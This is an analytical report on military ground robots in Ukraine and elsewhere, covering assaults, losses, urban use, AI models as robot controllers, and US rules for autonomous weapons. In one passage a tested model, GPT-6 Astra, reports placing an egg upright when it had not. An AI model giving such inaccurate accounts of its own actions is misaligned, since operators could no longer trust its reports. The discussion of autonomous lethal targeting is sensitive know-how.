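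UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* mentions only "dozens" of assaults by robots with gun turrets. If the brigade's 2% applied to the whole army, its robots would have carried out more than 2,000 combat missions by early September 2026. The two figures may be compatible if "combat" also covers guarding a position or blowing up a dugout. This brigade, which has a dedicated ground-robot battalion, also probably fights with robots more than most.

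Russia publishes much less. Its defence minister said that all-terrain vehicles, aerial drones and ground robots together delivered over 12,000 tonnes of cargo in 2025. Tarasov compares this with the 8 million tonnes that Russian military logistics moved for the war in 2024 and puts the robots' contribution at about 0.2%. The ground robots' actual share is smaller, since the 12,000 tonnes include cargo carried by the all-terrain vehicles and aerial drones. But weight is a poor measure of the robots' value, because a few kilograms of batteries can matter more to a cut-off position than tonnes of fuel at a railway station.

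Bidochko counts at least 32 Russian models, of which at least 20 have seen combat. The Lowy Institute reports that Russian use rose sharply during the winter of 2025 and that Russia is working on robots that would launch FPV drones. There is much less evidence of what armed Russian robots have achieved, and the main cases below are all Ukrainian.

### The assault near Lyptsi

In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi and Hlyboke, north of Kharkiv, without sending any soldiers forward in the first assault. *Ukraine's Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment* (Boyer, 2025), an analysis for the US Army's training command, describes ground robots with heavy machine guns, others carrying anti-tank mines as explosive charges, and FPV drones. Larger aircraft laid mines, watched the area and relayed signals.

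Boyer counts more than 50 machines in the attack. An officer who helped plan it put the number at around 30, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025). The lower figure may leave out some surveillance drones. Fewer than 100 soldiers took part, including planners and support staff. Each machine had its own pilot, and the pilots worked from different places and watched a shared video feed.

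The brigade commander gave the units a week to organise the assault, though Boyer dates the planning from July 2024, perhaps because the brigade was already preparing for such operations in general. The units rehearsed three times and moved the machines to their starting points two days before the attack, which took an hour or two.

Terrain caused more trouble than Russian forces did. A staff officer known as Shuhai said in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's First Robot-Only Assault* that planners needed new terrain data almost daily because one rainstorm could change the route. One ground robot got stuck, and another with a gun turret bogged down on the way back. Boyer lists two machines as lost, while the Kyiv Independent mentions only one stuck robot, which the unit later recovered. The brigade said Russian fire destroyed none of the robots.

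The position was in dense forest, where trees hid it from the aerial drones until an explosive robot exploded beside it and cleared the view. Infantry moved in as soon as the ground robots had finished and still held the position two months later. The robots replaced soldiers during the most dangerous hour of the operation, but they could not hold the position themselves.

The account is detailed and includes failures, which makes it more credible than a promotional video. But all three versions depend on what the brigade told journalists. Boyer cites another UNITED24 Media article for the claim that there were no losses to Russian fire, so the American paper does not independently confirm it.

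### The gun robot that held a crossroads

In the summer of 2025, a single Droid TW 12.7, a tracked robot with a heavy machine gun, did an infantry team's job at a contested crossroads for 45 days. It belonged to NC13, the robot company also involved in the July 2025 surrender near Kharkiv. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*, the story first appeared that November in an interview NC13's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, gave to the robot's manufacturer.

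A spokesperson for the 3rd Army Corps called the robot's 45-day mission "Ukraine's first fully robotic defensive operation of a position", according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). The robot drove to the position each day and withdrew to cover each evening, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*. Zinkevych says no soldiers were at the position, so aerial drones presumably had to watch the crossroads overnight.

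Drones also found the targets by day. Their pilots, from supporting units, reported Russian movement, and the operator then drove the robot into position and opened fire, according to Forecast International's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Rewriting the Rules of War*. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) describes the aerial surveillance as continuous. The robot's heavy gun could suppress attackers, which a small FPV drone cannot do for long.

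The turret holds only 300 rounds, enough for about 40 seconds of continuous fire at 450 rounds a minute. The crew serviced the robot every two days, which took about four hours at first and two hours after the unit bought more batteries, according to Charter97 (2026), relaying Business Insider's interview with Zinkevych. That account puts the crew about 4 km from the line of contact, while the corps spokesperson puts the operator some 10 km from the robot, so the crew may have been closer to the robot than its operator was.

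The corps says the robot stopped every attempted breakthrough and that no Ukrainians died. That result is hard to judge without knowing the number and size of the attacks. The spokesperson's phrase, "constant adversary attack", could mean a platoon every day or two men creeping forward. The case still shows that a remotely driven robot can do a repetitive and dangerous guard job for weeks, provided people nearby can keep it charged and loaded.

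### Infiltrators north of Dobropillya

In 2026, five Russian soldiers slipped behind Ukrainian lines and hid in a few small buildings north of Dobropillya, in Donetsk Oblast. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) reports that operators controlling three aerial drones and two ground robots killed all five. Each ground robot had a heavy machine gun, and no Ukrainian infantry took part.

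The task suited the two robots unusually well. The Russians were few, isolated and in a known place, and the robots could attack the buildings without going inside. The robots may also have faced fewer Russian drones behind Ukrainian lines than they would have on the way to a Russian trench. Robert Tollast, a land-warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Noone that Starlink had made operations like this possible, but warned that it was "not impervious" to jamming.

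Noone writes that the Russians never heard the robots. Surprise protects the machines but gives the people inside the buildings little chance to surrender. He doesn't explain how the operators established that nobody else was inside, which matters because the gun's bullets can pass through walls. The operators may have watched the buildings from above for hours, or they may have known only that five soldiers had gone in.

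### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

On 6 November 2026, Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* reported Russian claims of a much larger attack. Russian Telegram channels counted 28 ground robots from Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps: two with automatic grenade launchers, 18 with a pair of AT4 anti-tank launchers each, and eight explosive robots.

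24 Канал reports that the attack hit units of Russia's 144th Motor Rifle Division at the Chornyi Zherebets river in the Lyman area. Yigal Levin, an Israeli military commentator, pointed to video of the fight and to Russian posts calling it the largest filmed battle involving ground robots. Russian sources say they stopped the robots with air-dropped munitions and large numbers of FPV drones. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, also concludes that the Russian drones won.

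The force was less powerful than its number of robots suggests. An AT4 fires only once, so the 18 robots that carried two each had 36 shots in total and were of little use after firing them. A robot with two anti-tank launchers can damage a bunker but cannot keep a trench under fire while others approach. Only the two grenade launchers could do that, and losing both would have left the other robots without sustained covering fire.

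24 Канал argues that the attack succeeded as a precedent because it put no Ukrainian infantry at risk. Avoiding casualties is a benefit, but an assault usually aims to take ground, and this one failed. Axe thinks the defeat will not matter much, because Ukrainian factories are making tens of thousands of these robots and a later attack of the same size could succeed. That may be right if the defenders run short of drones, but it is less persuasive if an FPV drone remains cheaper than the ground robot it destroys.

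It is unclear how many of the 28 robots the Russians destroyed, how close the rest got, and whether Ukrainian drones supported them. In its headline, 24 Канал called the attack the first assault by robots alone, although the same article describes an assault by three robots in May. In that assault, Ukraine's 100th Mechanized Brigade used one robot as a distraction while another carried 300 kg of explosive to a Russian shelter. The attack at Lyptsi took place before the one in May.

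Ukrainian units have also tried carrying robots past the front line by sea and air. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat put a robot with a machine gun ashore on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, in the Black Sea. Bidochko writes that the robot engaged targets, but Noone calls the outcome unclear. In September the 3rd Army Corps used heavy bomber drones to drop explosive ground robots behind Russian lines, as RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's 3rd Corps makes history by dropping combat robots behind Russian lines* reported. An air drop avoids the long drive under enemy drones, but the robot must be light enough for an aircraft to lift and is probably hard to recover.

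### Fighting in towns

The robots near Lyptsi fought in a forest, and 24 Канал describes the objective near Lyman as a strip of trees. The crossroads may have had houses around it, but the accounts describe a gun covering a road rather than a search through buildings. The Dobropillya and Huliaipole cases are closer to urban combat. Near Huliaipole, Russian soldiers surrendered after a robot and several drones attacked them among houses. Neither case reportedly involved an armed robot going through a building room by room.

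Unarmed robots have been used much more in cities than armed ones. In Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad, two heavily contested cities in Donetsk Oblast, they carried out 90% of logistics operations, according to the Modern War Institute. This suggests that enough robots can get through damaged streets to keep soldiers supplied. It is weak evidence of how well armed robots could fire in those streets, because a supply robot can follow a route its crew has chosen and does not have to find targets.

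Experience in the countryside applies only partly to cities. Bidochko notes that a vehicle suited to a city may fail in dense woodland, and the reverse is just as likely. Mud matters less on a paved street, and walls may hide a robot from drones that would spot it in a field. But the same walls block the operator's signal. They also block the view of aerial drones, which found the targets in the Ukrainian cases but can't see people inside a house until they leave.

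Units may have used armed robots to search buildings without it being reported, because they film most of their successes from above and a robot in a cellar would produce much worse video. A more likely reason for the lack of reports is that attackers can often use explosives and aerial drones against a building without anyone having to search it. This is safer for the attackers but much worse for civilians inside.

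Ukrainian officials say people should stay in control of armed ground robots partly because civilians are present. According to Small Wars Journal, one official told Defense One that children and elderly people still live in contested areas, and that letting ground robots decide whom to kill would be "a very dangerous development".

### Explosive vehicles in Gaza City

The largest known use of uncrewed ground vehicles as weapons inside a city was by Israel in Gaza City. During its offensive there in August and September 2025, the Israeli military packed old M113 troop carriers with explosives, sent them into neighbourhoods by remote control and blew them up. Residents called them "explosive robots", though such a vehicle needs little more than remote steering and a detonator.

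The Israeli military said its demolitions in the city targeted Hamas tunnels, observation posts and booby-trapped buildings, and it ordered residents to leave. An empty vehicle can set off hidden bombs or bring down a building without exposing the engineers who would otherwise place charges by hand. Ukrainian crews give the same reason for using explosive robots, but the Israeli charges were far larger and the area was full of homes.

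Euro-Med Human Rights Monitor, a Geneva-based group that has been highly critical of Israel's conduct in the war, estimated in September 2025 that the military was destroying about 300 homes a day in Gaza City and neighbouring Jabalia. It attributed this to about 15 explosive vehicles carrying nearly 100 tonnes of explosives between them. That is an average of almost seven tonnes and 20 homes per vehicle. An M113 weighs only about 12 tonnes fully loaded, so the estimate for the explosives looks high. Twenty homes is more plausible where apartment blocks stand close together.

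Tarasov, by contrast, describes the use of explosive ground vehicles in both Ukraine and Gaza as sporadic. He finds that most documented cases involved obstacles, field fortifications or minefields. The two sources may be counting different things, since Tarasov surveys published military cases and Euro-Med relies heavily on people in Gaza. Independent journalists could not move freely in the city, so it is hard to establish how many vehicles the military used.

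Satellite analysis by the United Nations found damage to about 83% of the structures in Gaza City by late September 2025. Air strikes, artillery, bulldozers and hand-placed charges had also damaged the city over nearly two years of war, so the figure does not measure the damage from the explosive vehicles alone. Working out how much they caused would require matching individual explosions with images taken before and after.

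The main legal problem with these vehicles is proportionality, and better recognition software would do little about it. Remote control protects the engineers, but even when an operator correctly identifies a tunnel entrance, several tonnes of explosive still endanger everyone in the surrounding buildings, including people who could not or would not leave.

### How long robots last and how many people they need

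Losses are high, but there is no reliable rate for the whole Ukrainian fleet. One brigade reported losing two to five ground robots a day in late 2025, according to the chief executive of TENCORE, whom Bidochko cites. Replacing the 60 to 150 robots lost each month at that rate would cost roughly $700,000 to $1.7 million, based on the average marketplace price in 2026 of about $11,400 each.

A crew lost six robots trying to rescue a soldier who had been trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, before the seventh brought him back. Sending six successive teams of people over the same ground would have been unthinkable. The losses are consistent with another unit's estimate that robots sometimes fail to arrive four times out of five, a rate at which a crew would need five attempts on average to get one through.

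The common estimate that a robot survives three or four missions cannot be true everywhere. At 31,000 missions a month, it would mean losing about 8,000 to 10,000 robots a month. Even 50,000 new robots a year is only about 4,200 a month, so the average robot must last at least seven missions or the fleet would shrink. Robots may last three or four missions on the worst parts of the front and much longer on quieter routes.

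Counts of Russian losses are also unclear. By late November 2026, Ukraine said that it had hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots that year. But the General Staff's separate tally since 2022 stood at 3,213, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*. If both counted the same thing, the total since 2022 could not be smaller than the total for 2026 alone. The higher figure may include damaged machines and repeated hits on the same robot.

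Robots also need people to run them, even in assaults described as "without infantry". The Lyptsi assault used up to about three people per machine, if it involved 30 machines. Near Dobropillya, five operators fought five infantrymen, if each machine had its own operator. Bidochko writes that each additional drone still generally needs another operator, and that a supply route of 15 to 20 km can take hours of uninterrupted control.

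Mechanics, battery crews and aerial drone pilots support the operators. Ukrainian brigades attach workshops of 10 to 12 people to their unmanned-systems battalions, according to the Modern War Institute. The workshops make spare parts and change radio settings to cope with new jamming. A robot force can keep most of its soldiers several kilometres from the enemy, though it does not necessarily need fewer of them. For an army short of infantry, this distance may matter more than a smaller headcount.

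Just as importantly, ground robots depend on aerial drones. Friendly drones scout the route, find targets and sometimes relay the control link, while Russian drones destroy most of the ground robots that Ukraine loses. A commander who loses control of the air just above the battlefield may therefore lose the ground robots too. The attack near Lyman is probably the clearest example of this dependence.

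### What units choose to publish

As with the surrenders, most of these accounts come from a brigade, a manufacturer or a government that benefits from reporting successes, so they cannot be used to estimate a success rate. Brigades use videos to attract recruits and donations, and DevDroid sells the robot that held the crossroads.

Soldiers interviewed by Euromaidan Press said many units received robots without enough instructors or a clear idea of how to use them. Andrei Kushniarou, who commands the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, had seen operators send supply robots along the same route for half a year, which gave Russian drone pilots plenty of time to learn it. Videos rarely show the robots destroyed on such routes.

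Claims can also become stronger as other writers repeat them. Bidochko traces the widely quoted 30% cut in casualties to a 2024 General Staff model, which estimated that systematic use of ground robots could reduce losses in supported units by up to 30%. The Modern War Institute presents the 30% cut as already achieved, and Forecast International calls it confirmed. Bidochko describes the rescue as a 64 km mission, but the Modern War Institute places it 64 km inside Russian-held territory.

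24 Канал reported that robots effectively replaced about 6,000 infantrymen during the September 2026 offensive near Lyman, but it gave no calculation. The figure could refer to soldiers who would otherwise have carried supplies, trips that soldiers did not have to make, or something else.

The failed assault by 28 robots became widely known because the defenders publicized it. Russian channels had reasons to exaggerate the size of an attack they said they had beaten, but without them it might never have become public.

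## How much of an urban mission could run without an operator

An urban mission might require a robot to travel several kilometres to an apartment building, search it for enemy soldiers and return. Software can now do much of the travelling and some of the searching, though mostly in separate trials without gunfire. Nobody has shown that software can decide how to treat the people the robot finds.

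### One mission in six stages

| Stage | Best evidence that a machine can do it alone | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the building | a supply robot drove itself along 93% of a 20 km route | done in the field, on a suitable route scanned beforehand |
| Clear mines and obstacles | an uncrewed vehicle cleared mines in a US demonstration | trials only |
| Open a door and go in | several robots in laboratories and university buildings | trials only |
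| Search rooms and floors | four-legged robots in ordinary buildings | trials only |
| Decide who each person is and what to do | none; people decided in the documented ground-robot cases | not shown |
| Get out and drive back | self-driving on roads, but no complete trip out of a defended building | not shown as a whole |

Driving to the building is the only stage with evidence from combat. In Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026), the commander of the Lava regiment's ground robots says self-driving turns the operator from a driver into a dispatcher who steps in only when necessary. The next planned use is evacuation, which would test the return journey with a wounded person on board.

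The Washington Times (2026) reports that Overland AI's uncrewed Ripsaw M5 successfully demonstrated autonomous mine clearing. Soldiers who follow such a vehicle need to know how many mines it leaves behind, which a single demonstration can't establish.

Robots' ability to search buildings has advanced quickly. Three research teams tested their software on the Go2, a small four-legged robot from Unitree. In *RAEM* (2026), the robot explored a stairwell from the first floor to the fifth, climbing four staircases in a row. In *Multi-Floor Exploration for Ground Robots via an Incremental Reachable Graph* (2026), it explored one floor of a campus building in 321 seconds and the next in 226, because the software used the first floor's layout to predict the second's. All the computing ran on the robot, so this kind of search doesn't need a control link. *TravExplorer* (2026) set a harder task, finding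 a named target in real buildings, some with several floors. The robot succeeded in 32 of 50 trials (64%).

Finding one named object is easier than clearing a building. The robot can stop as soon as it sees the object, but to clear a building of soldiers it has to establish that none are left. If three people are hiding and the robot has an independent 90% chance of finding each, it finds all three only 73% of the time.

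Few projects have joined several stages together. Calvert and colleagues describe a 2021 demonstration in which a humanoid completed seven tasks in 22 minutes. It crossed rough ground and went through two doors by itself, then fetched a mock pipe bomb from the top of some stairs and put it in a bin. An operator with a virtual-reality headset cleared the debris, and the robot relied on printed markers to identify the type of door or staircase. A year later another humanoid, Nadia, crossed rough ground, went through two doors and got past some debris in seven minutes under full remote control. The tasks differed too much for a fair comparison, but automation had not yet made the work obviously faster.

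By July 2024 Nadia could search three rooms of a mock building in 7 minutes 45 seconds, going through doors five times and recovering from a blocked doorway. Of these trials, this one comes closest to a search of a whole building. But the system is designed for an operator who can watch each step and change the sequence while the robot works, so the trial is better evidence for supervised autonomy than for a robot working alone.

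### How failures add up

Each stage depends on the ones before it. If a robot completes each of *n* stages with probability *p*, and failures in different stages are independent, it completes the whole mission with probability *pⁿ*. For six stages:

| Reliability of each stage | Reliability of the mission |
|---|---|
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 98.3% | 90% |
| 99% | 94% |

A robot that completes each stage nine times out of ten would look impressive in a demonstration of one stage but would fail almost half its missions. The risk of failure also accumulates within a stage. *RAEM*'s stairwell run would have ended if the route planning had failed once. A robot with a 90% chance of climbing each staircase would get up all four about 66% of the time, so one successful run is weak evidence of high reliability.

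The published rates can't go directly into this formula. Lava's 93% is a share of the distance on one trip, not a share of successful trips, and many of the door tests end once the door is open.

Real failures are also not independent. Suppose smoke blinds the cameras on one mission in ten, making every stage fail, and nothing goes wrong on the other nine. Each stage is still 90% reliable, but the mission succeeds 90% of the time, so the formula is too pessimistic. However, backups fail together as well, since a second robot with the same cameras would be just as blind in the smoke.

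In other ways the formula is too optimistic. Laboratories usually start a test with a charged, undamaged robot in the right place. A robot that has driven to the front and climbed two floors may have a low battery, a drifting map and a cracked lens, so its chance of opening the next door is lower than the laboratory's figure.

### What a second attempt can fix

Retries can make a mission much more reliable. If a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, one retry raises a stage's success rate from 90% to 99%, and allowing one at every stage raises the mission's from 53% to 94%. But if half the failures have a lasting cause, such as a locked door or a handle the gripper can't hold, no number of retries can raise a stage's success rate above 95% or the mission's above 74%.

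Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, saw this problem when general AI models controlled simulated robot arms. All four models they tested scored zero at stacking bowls, mainly because they kept failing to grip the rim until they ran out of steps. A record of its earlier attempts helped one model put a block in a box. It succeeded in all four layouts with the record, but in only two without it. In both failures it repeated the same movements, and each run took more than three hours.

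A retry is useful only if the robot notices the failure, has time for another attempt and hasn't made things worse. A robot that misses a door handle loses a few seconds, but a fall down the stairs may end the mission, and no second attempt can undo a shot at the wrong person. Retries therefore help most with the stages that are already closest to working.

Sending another robot is a cruder way to retry, but it can work when the machines are expendable. One Ukrainian crew lost six robots trying to reach a trapped soldier and got him out with the seventh. This would work less well if the first robot had shown a building's defenders which door the next one would use.

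### Has anyone fielded full autonomy?

In their 2026 CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande say that nobody has fielded full autonomy on the machine itself, although they think Russia has come closest with the V2U, an attack drone. But later they say that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. The two statements are consistent only if the second uses "fully autonomous" more loosely, for example to include a drone that can finish an attack without a link to an operator.

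The looser meaning is easy to satisfy. The quadcopters reportedly sent towards Bakhmut to destroy everything they encountered would satisfy it, because they didn't need to tell one person from another. A ground robot could also satisfy it by shooting everyone in an apartment building. Full autonomy in a city is difficult mainly because the robot has to avoid harming most of the people it encounters.

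Later evidence about ground robots supports the stricter statement. TENCORE has yet to finish its software for moving without an operator, communications or GPS. The company told Militarnyi that its 17-hour combat mission in August was the world's first of its kind. But Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, points out that TENCORE had said only "maybe" in an interview published on 11 November, and had named no unit. Even if the claim is right, it concerns only driving. The Fort Knox demonstration went further, but there too an operator decided whether to attack.

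### General AI models as planners and programmers

General AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, are the newest candidates for filling these gaps. They can interpret pictures, follow instructions and write code, though they were not built for robots. A model could break an order such as "search the second floor" into steps, write the software that connects a robot's sensors, or choose each movement.

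A model that plans in ordinary language may propose a step such as "Carefully organize the workspace", which sounds sensible but matches nothing the robot can do. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) examines this problem. Checking each step against a list of the robot's skills before carrying it out removes impossible instructions, but a valid step can still fail because the robot can't see the object, can't reach it or has a hardware fault.

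AI can already do some robot programming much faster than non-specialists. In August 2025 two teams of Anthropic employees, none of them roboticists, tried to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. One team could use the company's Claude model. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks with a newer version, Claude Opus 4.7, working almost alone. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved commands. Opus 4.7 took under ten minutes in total on the four tasks that both teams had finished, including connecting to the dog's sensors, compared with about three hours for the faster team.

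Opus 4.7 still failed to bring the ball back. Its program moved the robot behind the ball but could not correct its pushes well enough when the ball rolled off course. People using a hand controller learned to bring the ball back with some practice, and a more experienced researcher managed to write a program that did it. The test left out low-level control of the robot's motors. For an army, models like this may reduce the work of setting up robots before they replace the person driving them.

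### What happens when the model takes the controls

Huang and colleagues tested models as direct controllers of a robot arm. At each turn, the model receives camera pictures, the positions of the robot's joints and a short record of earlier actions. It chooses where the arm should go next, and conventional software checks that the arm can get there and moves it. The scores below are out of 100 and include credit for partly finished tasks.

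| Model | Following instructions | Same tasks with degraded pictures | Harder manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99 | 68 | 46 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96 | 18 | 40 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 86 | 60 | 39 |

The models nearly always understood what to do but were weaker at the physical handling. On harder jobs such as pouring and scooping, specialised robot models on the same leaderboard scored 63 to 66. Scores for doors were relatively high, between 68 and 86. The degraded pictures had missing frames, blocked lenses and added noise, all of which a robot could encounter in a smoky building. Sol's score fell from 96 on clear pictures to 18 on degraded ones, so a good score on clear pictures can be a poor guide to performance in such conditions.

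The robotics company Galbot tested GPT-6 Astra on a wider range of simulated robots in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026). The model searched indoor scenes for a type of object using one forward-facing camera, without a map or GPS. It succeeded in 41 of 50 searches in one set of buildings and 28 of 50 in another, compared with 33 and 10 for the best specialised navigation program in the comparison.

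Those are good results for a model not trained to navigate robots, but it took long detours. In successful searches, the shortest possible route averaged about half the length of the model's route in the first set and two-fifths in the second. Some of this is unavoidable, because no searcher can know the shortest route in advance. In a defended building, though, each detour increases the chance of meeting an armed defender. The simulator also carried out each step and turn, so the model never had to keep a robot upright.

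When the model had to design a humanoid's walking movements itself, it failed all five attempts at one obstacle course, which a specialised program finished in about 13 seconds. The model took an average of 40 seconds per decision, and one 30-second run required 250 decisions, or more than two and three-quarter hours in total. The researchers paused the simulated physics during each wait, but a robot on a real staircase would fall well before the model produced its first decision.

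A sensible design would therefore give the general model only the slow decisions. On ten difficult two-armed tasks, Galbot had a learned robot policy propose movements and Astra correct them. This combination succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts, compared with 13 when Astra controlled the arms directly. The learned policy supplied about 86% of the movements, but Astra still had to review them. In another test, Astra reported that it had placed an egg upright when the egg was on its side. A search robot that made a similar mistake could report a room clear with someone still in it.

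Models of this size normally run in data centres, so a robot that depends on one needs a working connection, and jamming could cut it off from its planner as well as its operator. The Go2 that explored the campus building ran all its software on a small onboard computer. A smaller onboard model might combine some advantages of both approaches, but the results for the large models don't show how well it would do. Better models also wouldn't fix physical problems such as a flat battery or a jammed gun. During Nadia's trials in early 2024, faults in the arms and in the wiring network of the lower body often made the robot fall, and better planning would not have prevented those falls.

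### The people behind the robot

In a mission without an operator, nobody steers the robot or operates its payload between departure and return. Soldiers may still have loaded it, mapped its route and prepared to repair it.

CSIS counts three to six people involved in a single FPV drone strike. A pilot flies each drone, another operator watches sensor and electronic-warfare data, an engineer prepares the explosive and a commander approves the attack. Software that flew the drone would replace only the pilot. Armed ground robots also need crews to charge their batteries and reload their guns. The crew of the robot that held the crossroads did this every two days.

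Some of this work is easier to automate. TENCORE already has equipment that unloads a supply robot automatically at the end of its route, although no customer has asked for it to work without communications. A robot in standby uses little power, so it could guard a position for longer between charges. Soldiers still have to make repairs by hand, although American troops have 3D-printed replacement drone parts during field exercises, which shortens the wait for parts.

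Recovering a broken robot can put people back in the danger that the robot was meant to spare them. In June 2026 the US Army was looking for an autonomous vehicle to bring its disabled equipment out of combat zones, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Such a vehicle would have to reach the disabled machine, attach itself without knowing the machine's exact shape or weight, and pull it back over the same ground. It may be more practical to abandon a cheap supply robot, but the enemy could take the gun from an armed one.

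Lava's self-driving needed both a scan of the route and the regiment's specialists, who helped the software company Apex AI define what the robot should do and test it in the field. After heavy shelling, someone may have to scan the route again.

Letting one operator supervise several robots, as Lava aims to do, would reduce staffing the most. Suppose five robots each need help 7% of the time, as they would on Lava's good route at a steady speed. If they need it at random moments, two or more will want the operator at once only about 4% of the time. But Lava estimates that on typical routes software can manage only 20–30%. If that means software drives a quarter of each journey, even two robots would both need the operator 56% of the time, and one would have to stop and wait where drones could find it.

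## Approval, legal review and responsibility

An American ground robot whose operator chooses every target can enter service through the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing process. If software can choose the targets, senior officials usually have to approve the robot twice, before formal development and again before fielding. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) assigns both decisions to the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first decision, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

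### Which robots need senior approval

The table applies these rules to different versions of a robot with a gun turret and a jammer.

| Version | Senior approval |
|---|---|
| An operator picks every target, even if software suggests them | not needed |
| Software shoots down drones attacking the robot while an operator supervises | not needed |
| Software does the same with nobody supervising | needed |
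| Software jams drones by itself | not needed |
| Software picks people to shoot while an operator supervises | needed |

The exemption for supervised defence applies only to equipment as targets, so it covers firing on an FPV drone but not on a man walking up to steal the robot's gun. The turret may defend bases, crewed vehicles and uncrewed vehicles, but soldiers on foot are not on the list. Read literally, the exemption covers a robot that protects itself from drones but not one that protects the squad beside it. In a narrow street, it would be hard to tell which the robot was protecting.

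A gun with an unused autonomous mode is harder to classify. Weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes need approval, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode in which they are "intended" to work autonomously. A military service might claim the exemption if it bought a sentry like South Korea's Super aEgis II and promised to use only the mode that needs an operator's password. The service would have to document its reasoning, and a working group of Pentagon officials would advise only if asked.

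Approval is also limited to a particular use. If the algorithms, targets or surroundings later change "substantially", the weapon needs new approval. Moving a robot from an empty border strip to an inhabited city would presumably count as a substantial change. It is less clear whether retraining its software on pictures of a new district would.

In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the Directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had needed senior review. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), an official said in August 2023 that the review process had started, but the Pentagon would not discuss particular weapons. Just Security knew of no report that the United States had authorised an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no official denial that it had. Outsiders therefore cannot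 tell whether any ground robot has been through the review, or how often officials refuse approval.

### What the tests have to show

Even weapons that do not need senior approval must be tested. The tests have to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. In a city, such enemies would include fighters who hide their rifles.

The weapon must also finish each attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get the operator's input before continuing. Suppose a commander sends a robot to attack fighters in one apartment building, and a man runs out of the back door into the next street. The robot must stop or get the operator's input before following him. If jamming has cut the control link, it can't get that input, so it must stop.

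Before development, the senior officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they check that crews understand the controls and that engineers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly. They also need evidence that somebody is watching for changes in the surroundings or data that could make the weapon fail.

The Directive gives no figures for acceptable risk or reliability, although the under secretary for research is supposed to oversee minimum thresholds for both. The Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and reasonably adds that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. Two officials could therefore follow the rules and still reach opposite decisions about a robot that wrongly identified one civilian in a thousand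 as a target during testing.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the separate sections that require testing and legal review, so a robot would still need both, but the senior reviewers would not judge whether the testing was good enough.

AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now gives the Pentagon 30 days to notify the defence committees of such a waiver, with its reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The Pentagon can put some of this in a classified annex. Because the notice comes after the decision, soldiers could use the robot for weeks before any member of Congress knows. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must also report changes to the Directive within 30 days, and must report every year until the end of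 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the Directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. It does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. Congressional committees may know more, because the law entitles them to notice of any change.

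The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives some idea of what a revision might contain. It blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI. It also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A robot with a supervisor and a stop button could meet that definition without anyone approving its targets. The memorandum's passage on accountability makes commanders answer for civil liberties, censorship and unlawful surveillance, but does not mention people wrongly killed in war.

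*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), by lawyers at Crowell & Moring, said the update could radically change American policy. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, was less worried. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he said he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he also thought Congress should write into law the human role in decisions to use force. A defence official told NOTUS that, under the Directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop", although the Directive doesn't require this.

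A Senate committee had approved its own rules by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). NOTUS reports that the Senate's defence bill would turn some of the Directive's testing rules into law and make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define that phrase.

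### Autonomous Warfare Command

While the update was due, the Pentagon also began to reorganise the people who would buy and use these machines. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026).

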